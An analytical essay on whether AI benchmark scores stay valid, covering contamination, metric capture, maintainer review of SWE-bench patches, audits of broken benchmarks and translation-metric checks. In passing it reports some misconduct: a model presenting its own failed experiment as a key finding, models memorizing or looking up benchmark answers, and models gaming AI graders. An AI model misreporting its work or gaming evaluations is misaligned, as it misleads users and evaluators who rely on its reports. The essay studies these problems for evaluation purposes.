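Private items from a different source or a later date may also be harder than the public ones. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) pairs public and private benchmarks from the same domain and combines the differences into a "rugged score". But two tests on the same subject can easily differ in difficulty, and a model that has seen neither would then score differently on them too.

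A reference model that can't have seen the items helps separate difficulty from exposure. Suppose a new model scores 80% on the public items and 70% on the private ones, while a model that finished training before either set existed scores 60% and 52%. The older model's 8-point gap must come from difficulty. By simple subtraction, exposure accounts for the other 2 points of the new model's 10-point gap.

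That subtraction is too crude, because harder items lower scores in the middle of the scale more than scores near the top. Under the type of formula the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, an increase in difficulty that lowers the older model's score from 60% to 52% would lower the new model's score only from 80% to 74%. Exposure would then account for about 4 points. The same effect could help explain why the most accurate models lost least on ImageNetV2.

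Even a gap of zero between scores on old and fresh items leaves most questions about a score open. Training a model on a test's format raises its score on fresh items as much as on old ones, because the format is the same. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives three conditions for treating a passing result as evidence of ability: the benchmark resembles the intended work, the model has had no access to the solution, and the grader rejects wrong answers. Fresh items test only the second condition.

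### Agreement with other tests

In 1959, Donald Campbell, who later wrote about the corruption of social indicators, worked with the psychologist Donald Fiske on how to tell what a test measures. A test of reasoning should agree with other tests of reasoning (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of something else (discriminant validity). They also recommended measuring each property by several methods, since two questionnaires may agree only because both are questionnaires.

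Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this idea to 56 benchmarks. They ran 53 models from 31 families on up to 1,000 items per benchmark. They sorted the benchmarks into four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal. They dropped four benchmarks that hardly separated the models and four on which answer format had distorted the results. For every pair of the remaining 48, they calculated the correlation between the two rankings of the models.

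The capability tests agreed with one another even when they were meant to measure different abilities. Rankings on a reasoning test often matched those on a knowledge test as closely as they matched those on another reasoning test. Zhu's factor study found much the same, with a single factor explaining most of the shared variation. A reader therefore learns from a high reasoning score that the model is generally capable, but learns little about its reasoning in particular.

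Safety tests had the opposite problem. Rankings from two tests of the same concept (refusal, bias, or the ability to detect unsafe content) often had correlations near or below zero. A company's good result on one refusal benchmark therefore gives readers little reason to expect a good result on another. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these tests are badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated properties, but in either case one score can't represent the whole concept.

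To check these patterns item by item, the researchers predicted whether each model would get each item right on pairs of benchmarks. They compared predictions that used one ability estimate per model for both benchmarks with predictions that used a separate estimate for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher prediction than a wrong one. Using separate estimates raised AUC by only 0.012 on average for two capability tests of the same concept, but by 0.032 for two safety tests of the same concept.

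The largest gain, 0.062, came from pairing tests of refusal with tests of over-refusal, which penalize models for turning down harmless requests. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Developers designed over-refusal tests to catch a fault that refusal tests miss, so a separate benchmark is clearly justified here.

The researchers measured how much the agreement between benchmarks depended on sharing a concept and on sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice or marking by an AI judge. As Campbell and Fiske had feared, method mattered, and format had about twice the effect of concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers distinguished only between AI judges and all other formats, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more similarly to other multiple-choice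 tests than to refusal tests marked by an AI judge.

Agreement between test scores is a weaker check for metric capture when AI judges mark the tests. If a developer tuned a model to suit those judges, its scores on all those tests would rise together and appear to confirm one another.

Some tests seem to measure something other than what they are named for. In one item from BBQ, a bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in companies' recent release announcements.

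Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for general ability, which makes almost any two capability tests agree. The usual control is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores would agree among models of equal general ability:

(a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

Here a is the correlation between the two scores, and b and c are their correlations with general ability. If a is 0.7 and both b and c are 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.06/0.36, or about 0.17. General ability, which would have shown up on any test, accounts for nearly all the agreement in this example.

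Release date also needs to be controlled for, because two abilities that improve every year will correlate across models of different ages even if they have nothing else in common. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for half of the variation in the common factor, which implies a correlation of about 0.71. If two tests each had that correlation with release date and a correlation of 0.79 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for release date would be 0.58. Desai and colleagues made a simpler check by analysing models from before and after October 2024 separately, and their main findings held in both groups.

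Whether to control for general ability depends on the claim. Someone who says that a test measures social reasoning specifically has to show that it improves prediction beyond what general ability provides. A buyer who only wants the model that will do best can use the uncorrected correlation, because they don't need to know why the score predicts well.

### Predicting results on other tasks

Tests can agree with each other and still fail to predict performance outside them. A stronger check is criterion validity, which is how well scores predict that outside performance. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) examined it for common sense. They tested 23 open-weight models from six families on four well-known benchmarks (WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA) and on a repaired version of each, with faulty items removed or the text reworded. Their criteria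 were eight tasks that require unstated everyday knowledge, such as identifying someone's mistaken belief, recognizing sarcasm or noticing that a sequence of physical events is impossible.

The repairs made no reliable difference to prediction. Three of the four repaired benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals had, which is unsurprising for those that mostly kept the same items. Only WinoWhat, a reworded WinoGrande that Gevers and Daelemans had helped to create, changed the ranking substantially. It also predicted results on the false-belief task much less well, with a correlation of 0.35 compared with 0.88 for the original. Cleaner items are still worth having because they make it clearer what a wrong answer means, but an evaluator can't assume that they also make the score more useful.

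The originals were not very useful for choosing a model either. They predicted performance on two tasks fairly well, one on false beliefs and another, called TRIP, on physical events, but had little or no consistent relationship with most of the others. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places on average, compared with about 7.7 for two completely unrelated rankings of 23 models.

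Benchmarks were no better at predicting performance on tasks that shared their subject. Across the whole study, matched pairs, such as a benchmark of social common sense and a social task, had weaker correlations than mismatched ones.

Gevers and Daelemans then controlled for model size, model family and results on three tests of language, mathematics and science. No relationship remained statistically significant. This isn't strong evidence that none exists, because so many controls leave little information in 23 models. Even without correction for the number of comparisons, a partial correlation had to be roughly 0.5 or more to be significant.

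Another analysis was more favorable to the benchmarks. The researchers fitted a prediction rule to five of the families and tested it on the sixth. For TRIP, adding the commonsense scores to size and general ability raised the share of variation explained from 4% to 45%. For false beliefs, the rule did worse than guessing the average until the commonsense scores were added, when it explained 48% of the variation. For sarcasm and a task about interpreting emotions, every rule did worse than guessing the average.

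A standard calculation shows how much uncertainty comes from the number of models. It converts a correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models, finds the 95% interval on that scale, and converts its limits back to correlations. The table gives these intervals for an observed correlation of 0.6.

| Models compared | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.6 |
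|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 23 | 0.25 to 0.81 |
| 53 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

With ten models, a correlation of 0.6 is compatible with both no relationship and a very close one. The uncertainty is even greater when some models come from the same family, because they share data and methods and so aren't independent cases.

Correlations are also weaker when a task has few items. The emotion task had only 31, so a model's score could have a standard error of up to about 9 points. If real differences between models were of similar size, half the variation in scores would be noise, and a true correlation of 0.8 with a perfectly reliable benchmark would show up as about 0.57 (0.8 × √0.5). Some of the poor prediction may therefore come from noise in the task scores.

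The tasks are also tests. The researchers scored them the same way as the benchmarks, by checking which of several given answers each model assigned the highest probability. Predicting scores on these tasks is a step towards criterion validity, but people don't typically use a language model to pick the right label for a sentence from a list.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

In software, a natural criterion is whether the people responsible for a project would accept a model's work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tests this directly for SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for 95 of its 500 items. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed the patches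 on GitHub, as in their normal work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% so that the models wouldn't look worse than they were. A model with 34% of its patches accepted, for example, would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

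Even after the adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They complained of poor style and disregard for the project's conventions, but also of patches that broke other code or failed to fix the reported fault. The tests had rejected a valid repair in only one of the 27 items where maintainers looked at failed patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, by contrast, warns that tests written for one particular change can be too strict.

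The study is strong evidence that a score of 60% does not mean a model can fix 60% of a project's reported faults without help. It is weaker evidence of metric capture. The tests never measured style, so the gap may have existed before any developer cared about the score. Capture would make the gap widen over time, but it is uncertain whether that happened. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best of their time, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

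A score can still reflect real progress when the gap is large. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of items that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, while acceptance hardly changed. But many of the later model's rejected patches had only stylistic faults where the earlier model's had failed outright. The score reflected this progress, which acceptance mostly missed because it is a yes-or-no outcome. When models had similar scores, however, the score did not show a difference that mattered to maintainers. GPT-5 passed 61 items, one more than Claude Opus 4, but its code quality was substantially worse.

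METR also notes that the agents had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments. Better instructions might remove many of the complaints about style. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks and may have recognized some of the old human patches. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

### Grading real work by hand

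Epoch AI has used its own staff's work as a criterion for evaluating models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that the staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research and analysing data. For each task, graders check a model's output against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 65%.

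Despite the score of 65%, Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An automatic test of whether the code ran might well have missed this error.

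A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI had given Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 on that index, and GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. But on Epoch's own hand-graded tasks, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%, and neither met the standard for employees.

Such a gap doesn't show that the index has stopped working. An index can predict well across all models and poorly among the best ones, an effect that statisticians call range restriction. If r is the correlation across all models, and the models a buyer compares have only a fraction u of the original spread in index scores, the correlation among them is

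ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

provided that the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter throughout. With r at 0.8 and u at 0.3, this gives 0.24/0.646, or about 0.37. At a tenth of the original spread it is 0.13. The index is no less valid than before, but the differences it can detect have mostly gone, while the differences it misses are as large as ever.

Two models with identical index scores can therefore have quite different work scores. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of work scores around the regression line is √(1 − 0.64), or 0.6, times their overall standard deviation. For the difference between two tied models, the multiplier is 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85. If work scores across all models had a standard deviation of 20 points, a 17-point difference between tied models would be ordinary.

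For the same reason, a high correlation can be less informative than it looks. A correlation of 0.9 between a benchmark and some outcome, calculated across models from very weak to very strong, shows that the benchmark can separate strong models from weak ones. Customers usually want to know which of three strong models to buy, so they need a correlation calculated among strong models.

Epoch's tasks also come from only one employer. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked the models in the opposite order, using 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, chip design and finance. They put GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, though they called it bad at software engineering. Both results can be right, because the two sets of tasks require different skills. "Real work" is as broad a term as "reasoning", so a buyer should look for the criterion closest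 to their own work.

Scores also depend on how the grader counts success. Epoch gives credit for each requirement that an output meets, whereas the Remote Labor Index gives credit only for whole projects. If a project has ten requirements and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each independently, it would average 90% with partial credit but meet all ten only about 35% of the time. The index's evaluators compare AI work on freelance jobs, such as architecture and video, with what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When the index began, the best agent managed 2.5%.

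Companies can also observe how often AI agents succeed in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that benchmark-based charts greatly overstate the length of task that AI can complete in practice.

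Naam is right that such charts are based on tidy tasks that a program can mark, and the merge study is independent evidence of a gap. But the success rate at work depends on which tasks people give the agents. If researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than ability. A fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but becomes less representative of how people use the models, so a careful evaluator would want both kinds of evidence.

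### When the criterion is also a target

A criterion can validate a score only if it is free of whatever distorted the score. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is a commentator's impression rather than a measurement, but it points to a danger in validating one AI-graded test against another, because the same distortion may affect both.

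Suppose a model's test score is again g + h + e, where g is real ability, e is random error, and h is now skill at impressing AI judges. The criterion is a set of work samples that an AI judge marks, so it also equals g + h plus its own error. If g and h each have a variance of 1, each error has a variance of 0.5, and all are independent, the test and the criterion correlate at 2/2.5, or 0.8. If the criterion reflected only ability and error, the correlation would be 1/√(2.5 × 1.5), or about 0.52, so the flawed criterion makes the test look much better than it is.

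Scores based on human judgement can also stop predicting what matters. People can prefer a confident or well-formatted answer to a correct one, and a company can tune its models to that preference, as Meta did with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. METR mentions that open-source projects may also gradually change their standards as agents write and review more code. A higher acceptance rate could then mean that maintainers had become more lenient or had come to rely on other agents to check the work.

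Evaluators can reduce the risk by choosing criteria that have little in common with the test. If a score depends on automatic tests, human review is a better check than more automatic tests. A later outcome, such as whether a patch caused new faults within a year, is better still because it doesn't depend on anyone's first impression. It also helps if little depends on the result of the check. METR's maintainers didn't know whose work they were reading, and when developers trained the models, no model's reputation depended on the maintainers' answers. If companies began to advertise acceptance rates, developers would have a reason to train for acceptance as well.

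## Repeating the test, and repairing or retiring a metric

A validation study covers particular models at a particular time, and its result can go out of date even if nobody changes the test. Developers train new models in new ways, and these may get their scores differently from the models in the study. Training data grows to include discussions of the test and copies of its answers. The stakes can also rise, which is enough to make a score less informative in Frankel and Kartik's model.

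### Setting the rules before the test

An evaluator who plans to recheck a metric should first write down what people use the score for. The claim should be specific enough to test, which "It measures coding ability" is not. A better claim is "It helps a company choose which leading model should repair faults in its software." One criterion for testing it is the share of repairs that the company's engineers accept.

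The evaluator should also decide what result would count as failure before seeing any results, because anyone who sets the limit afterwards can choose whether the metric passes. In METR's merge study, maintainers' acceptance was 24 points below the automated score, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 29 points. METR was doing research and had set no pass mark. An evaluator who had agreed in advance to tolerate a gap of 15 points would conclude that the score had failed as an estimate of acceptance. With a limit of 20 points, which falls inside the interval, the result would be inconclusive and the evaluator would need more reviews.

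A fixed date makes it harder to put off an unwelcome check, but a check should be done right away after events such as a sudden jump in scores, a leak of test items, a new training method, or a decision by customers or regulators to start relying on the score. The right interval between checks also depends on how quickly developers learn the test, which Truong and colleagues' correction rate takes into account.

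Someone other than the scored party should run the check. What to do next depends on the kind of fault it finds.

| Finding | Likely fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find unfair or lenient items | Defective test | Repair or remove the items and rescore every model |
| Models do worse on new items of equal difficulty | Exposure to the old items | Replace the items |
| Scores hold up on new items, but the gap to the criterion has widened | Training for the test's format, or a change in the criterion | Change the metric or limit its use |
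| The top models' scores are too close to separate | Saturation | Add harder items, and keep the old ones for weaker models |
| Scores no longer predict the criterion for the stated use | Loss of validity | Retire the metric for that use |

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

To build SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and it kept 500. It published its next audit in February 2026, after progress on the benchmark had slowed and the company wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures.

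The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. One test required a function named get_annotation, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour. One of these problems came from a change that had fixed three bugs, but the problem's description covered only one. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

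The 59.4% figure represents 82 unfair problems, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems are unfair. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because unfair problems are more common among those a strong model fails. If nobody could solve the 82 problems without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best model scored 80.9%, so the slowdown may have been due as much to the test as to the models.

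An audit of failures also tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because a wrong repair that passes is counted as a success. METR's maintainers found some such repairs.

OpenAI first noticed signs of memorization when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a setting that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning included the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID.

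This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. It is weaker evidence for OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement, because OpenAI didn't report how many problems each model had memorized or how many points this added to its score. The 31 near-impossible problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the six-month gain from 74.9% to 80.9%, so either memorization or better models could have produced a gain of that size.

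The faulty tests date from before the benchmark became important, so they are not signs of capture. The memorization is harder to classify, because a single probe of three models can't show whether developers filtered their data less carefully as the score became more important.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its check for memorization had found fewer and milder cases in Pro, but it reported no comparable audit of Pro's tests. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit and withdrew its recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%). Because the filter had examined all 731 tasks, the resulting estimate of about 30% is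 more representative of Pro as a whole than the 59.4% figure is of Verified.

The best score is too high for all the broken tasks to have been impossible. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but by the lower count only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. About 30 of the 200 broken tasks had tests that were too lenient. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 26 tasks with other faults, such as hidden requirements. It may have worked out the requirements from the surrounding code or remembered the fixes.

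Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings for both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone could drop the broken tasks and recalculate the scores. But a repaired Verified would have had little room left to separate the best models. A model that solved 404 of the original 500 problems would score 97% on the 418 that remained if none of its successes were on the 82 flawed problems, and 89% if 31 of them were.

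Companies kept reporting the scores even though they knew about the faults. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a Pro score with a note that laboratories had seen evidence of memorization. Anthropic added a similar footnote to its results for Claude Opus 4.7.

### The yearly check on translation metrics

Machine translation researchers regularly retest their metrics. Their annual conference, WMT, has compared automatic metrics with human judgements since 2008, according to *Remedy* (2025). Each round uses new texts and that year's translation systems.

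The need for repeated checks was clear by 2020. *Tangled up in BLEU*, published that year, describes a round in which the leading metrics had correlations of up to 0.9 with human ratings across many systems, but sometimes correlated negatively with those ratings when only the best four systems were compared.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers a round with 16 language pairs and about 20 translation systems for each. Human annotators marked errors in the translations and, for 14 of the pairs, also scored each translation from 0 to 100. The organizers then tested how well the scores from 48 automatic metrics matched human judgments of which systems were better.

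For each pair of systems, they calculated a p-value from the human ratings and another from the metric's scores. Each p-value indicates how easily chance could explain one system's lead over the other. The pair then counts for

1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

and the average over all pairs is the metric's agreement with people. If the human ratings give a p-value of 0.30 and the metric gives 0.02, for example, the pair counts for 0.72. A metric therefore loses agreement by showing a clear winner where people's ratings leave the matter open.

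Some developers tune their translation systems to score well on particular metrics. To see how this affected the results, Lavie and colleagues repeated the analysis using only systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned this way, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| Metric | How it scores a translation | Agreement, all systems | Agreement, selected systems |
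|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | A language model judges it | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | Counts character sequences shared with a human translation | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET22 | A model trained on human ratings predicts its quality | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| COMETKiwi22 | A similar model, without a human translation to compare | 0.526 | 0.551 |

COMET22, a likely target for developers, was 0.080 behind the much simpler metric chrF when all systems were included, but only 0.016 behind when the organizers left out systems that were likely to be tuned. This is some of the clearest evidence of metric capture in regular use, though the organizers had to judge which systems to leave out, and the remaining systems also differed in other ways.

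Capture explains much less of the poor result for COMETKiwi22, a leading metric of its kind in 2022. Its agreement rose by only 0.025. The organizers suggest that harder and longer texts and a wider range of languages may have contributed to the year's unusual results.

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) measured the distortion directly. They had a model produce 20 candidate translations of each text and used a metric to pick the one most similar, on average, to the others. When they used COMET to pick English-to-Chinese translations, the COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38, but chrF fell from 43.23 to 39.75. A gain of more than one COMET point normally means that people prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think that figure is probably too high when COMET is also used to pick the translations.

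People generally prefer translations chosen by this method, but the score exaggerates the benefit. COMETKiwi's score also rose, and metrics trained on similar data can share the same biases, so switching to a related metric is a poor check.

Pombal and colleagues also tested a repair. They used systems that had not been tuned on a metric to learn how its scores normally relate to those of other metrics. For a tuned system, they replaced the metric's score with one predicted from the other metrics. When checked against human ratings from 2024, the corrected scores ranked systems and translations more accurately than the original scores did for most language pairs. The repair needs some metrics that the tuning hasn't distorted.

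WMT's organizers treat metric rankings as provisional for the same reason. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their metric-based results might be biased towards systems that use metrics to choose their translations, and said that the official ranking would rely on human evaluation.

WMT (2026) again used human ratings as the standard. It also invited participants to write examples that metrics would score incorrectly, which can reveal weaknesses that ordinary texts do not.

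*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces some of that year's results. Agreement was 0.924 for the best AI judge, 0.890 for chrF and 0.862 for COMET22. The same COMET22 model had scored 0.709 a year earlier, so the rise can't mean the metric improved. The languages, texts and translation systems had changed, and the organizers had also changed how they calculated agreement.

A change to the metric can also make a validation result inapplicable. Tencent validated its own metric, TransRubric, on the 2026 data with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, but used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5 as judges to compare translation models. With those judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in its thinking mode had the highest average score. On GEMBA, a metric with a different AI judge, the same model came fourth and Claude Opus 5.5 came first.

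The judge may have favoured its own model's translations, a tendency that Pombal and colleagues note in AI judges. But the top four GEMBA scores were within 0.6 points, so the difference in ranking is weak evidence. Tencent tested the DeepSeek and Qwen judges separately on 651 translations. The judges agreed with an expert standard on 59.9% of comparisons, against an average of 54.7% for ten human annotators.

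### How benchmarks lose their usefulness with age

It would be easier to schedule checks if benchmarks aged at a predictable rate. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for patterns in 60 text benchmarks. Their index of saturation is

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

where s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models and SE is the standard error of the difference. The closer S is to 1, the harder it is to tell the top models apart.

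Saturation was high or very high, with an index of at least 0.7, in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. The share with this level of saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant, although age was one of the more consistent predictors of saturation in an analysis of many properties together. Because over two-fifths of the youngest benchmarks were already saturated, evaluators can't safely wait several years before checking for saturation.

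The estimate that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items with its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. A benchmark with 500 items therefore counts as if it had about 22. If its top models score around 80%, the index classifies it as highly saturated whenever the first and fifth models are within about 7 points of each other. With the ordinary standard error, the limit would be about 1.5 points. Both methods ranked the benchmarks similarly, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category of saturation.

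The index also makes larger benchmarks look less saturated for the same gap in scores, so the finding that they saturate less partly results from the formula. Akhtar and colleagues found no benefit from keeping test items private, but only four of their benchmarks were private, too few to settle the matter.

They recommend that designers decide in advance when to revise, expand or retire a benchmark, for example once the leading models become statistically indistinguishable. That trigger would detect saturation but could miss capture, since a captured metric may still separate models clearly while ranking them wrongly.

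### Validation in banking and medicine

Banks use models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default and how much their investments could lose. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two American bank supervisors, issued joint guidance on checking such models. It asked banks to review each model at least once a year, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and assign validation to people independent of the model's development and use. It also said these people needed enough influence in the bank to get problems fixed.

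A 1996 rule from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, shows how to set a failure threshold in advance. A bank's model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The supervisor counts how often losses exceeded the estimate over 250 trading days. Up to four times is acceptable, five to nine can raise the capital the bank must hold, and after ten or more, the supervisor presumes the model is wrong.

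Supervisors can calculate how often this rule gives the wrong result. If days are independent, a correct model has about an 11% chance of five or more excesses and a 0.03% chance of ten or more. A bad model that allows excesses on 3% of days still has about a 13% chance of looking acceptable. A company that regularly receives AI-written code could set similar thresholds for the rate at which its engineers reject code that passed the tests.

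A case from medicine shows the danger of relying on correlations. Doctors often judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood pressure that stands in for an outcome such as survival. In the 1980s, they gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients who had more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

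Irregular heartbeats predicted death among patients in general, but suppressing them with these drugs made death more likely. A benchmark may likewise predict useful work among models that weren't tuned for it but be a poor guide for models that were. A revalidation study should therefore include heavily tuned models and report their results separately, which Lavie and colleagues' comparison makes possible.

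Regulators still use surrogates because waiting for survival data can delay a useful drug by years. The American Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, provided the company runs further trials. In 2008 it approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because the drug delayed the growth of tumours. It revoked the approval in 2011, after further trials failed to show that patients lived longer or better. AI evaluators could likewise recommend a new benchmark provisionally and set a date by which someone must compare it with real work.

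### Official guidance on AI evaluation

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, recommends that organizations regularly reassess whether their metrics are appropriate, with help from independent assessors or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. The framework is voluntary and leaves most of the details open, including any general failure threshold.

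The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, also voluntary, asks developers of models with systemic risk to make their evaluations valid and reproducible. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. It focuses on whether a model is safe and doesn't set out when to retire a benchmark.

In late 2025, NIST, the same American agency, published a background page on cheating by models under test. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule. This definition suits revalidation, because an unintended solution makes a score misleading whatever the instructions said. NIST also notes that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that do the task as intended. In one of its examples, Scale AI found that models were looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking a website that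 hosted many of the benchmarks reduced performance by about 15%.

### Keeping old and new scores comparable

When a new test replaces an old one, their scores can't be compared directly to track progress, since 60% on the new test may represent more ability than 80% on the old one. Examiners solve this by linking the two scales, using either items that appear on both tests or people who take both. AI evaluators can easily run older models on both tests while those models remain available.

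Suppose a model scores 80% on the old test and 40% on the new one, and both tests follow the Epoch Capabilities Index's formula with equal slopes. The model's odds of success are 4 to 1 on the old test and 2 to 3 on the new one, so they are six times as high on the old test. If a later model scores 60% on the new test, its odds there are 3 to 2. Its expected odds on the old test are six times that, or 9 to 1, which is a score of 90%.

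Contamination can make the link between the tests inaccurate. If ten points of the first model's 80% come from memorized answers, its score without them is 70%, and its odds of a correct answer are only 3.5 times as high on the old test as on the new one. The later model's equivalent score is then 84%. Evaluators should therefore link the tests using models that probably haven't seen either set of items. They should use several, since one model may be unusually good at one test.

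Linking errors also build up each time a test is replaced. If each link has an independent standard error of 2 points, a comparison across four links has a standard error of 4. Linking assumes that both tests measure the same ability, so an evaluator who replaces short bug fixes with week-long projects may do better to start a new record than to link the scores.

### The cost of checking, and who decides

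Repeating or repairing a test requires expert labour more than any other resource. Building Verified took about 5,100 individual reviews, auditing its 138 hard problems took at least 828, and the engineers' audit of Pro took about 1,430. WMT's organizers dropped English–Korean from their 2026 task because they couldn't obtain human ratings, and English–Japanese because they might not be able to.

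Human annotators also disagree with each other. In Tencent's comparison, ten annotators' scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points on a 100-point scale. An evaluator who uses one annotator per translation could easily mistake a difference between annotators for a difference between systems.

A first check can take much less work than a full audit. If 30% of Pro's tasks were broken, a random sample of 100 would have given an estimate within about 9 percentage points of that figure 95% of the time. With five engineers per task, that sample would have required 500 reviews, which OpenAI could have done before recommending the benchmark. AI agents can reduce the work further. In the Pro audit, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' in 74% of the cases that the agents had flagged. People would still need to review a sample of the tasks that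 the agents passed, since the agents may miss faults, though people may miss the same ones.

Whoever decides that a metric has failed has power over the companies it ranks. OpenAI helped create Verified, competed on it, audited it and then advised everyone to stop using it. Its reasons were sound, and nothing suggests that it acted to gain an advantage. But a company in this position could retire a benchmark when a competitor takes the lead, or put off an audit while its own model is ahead.

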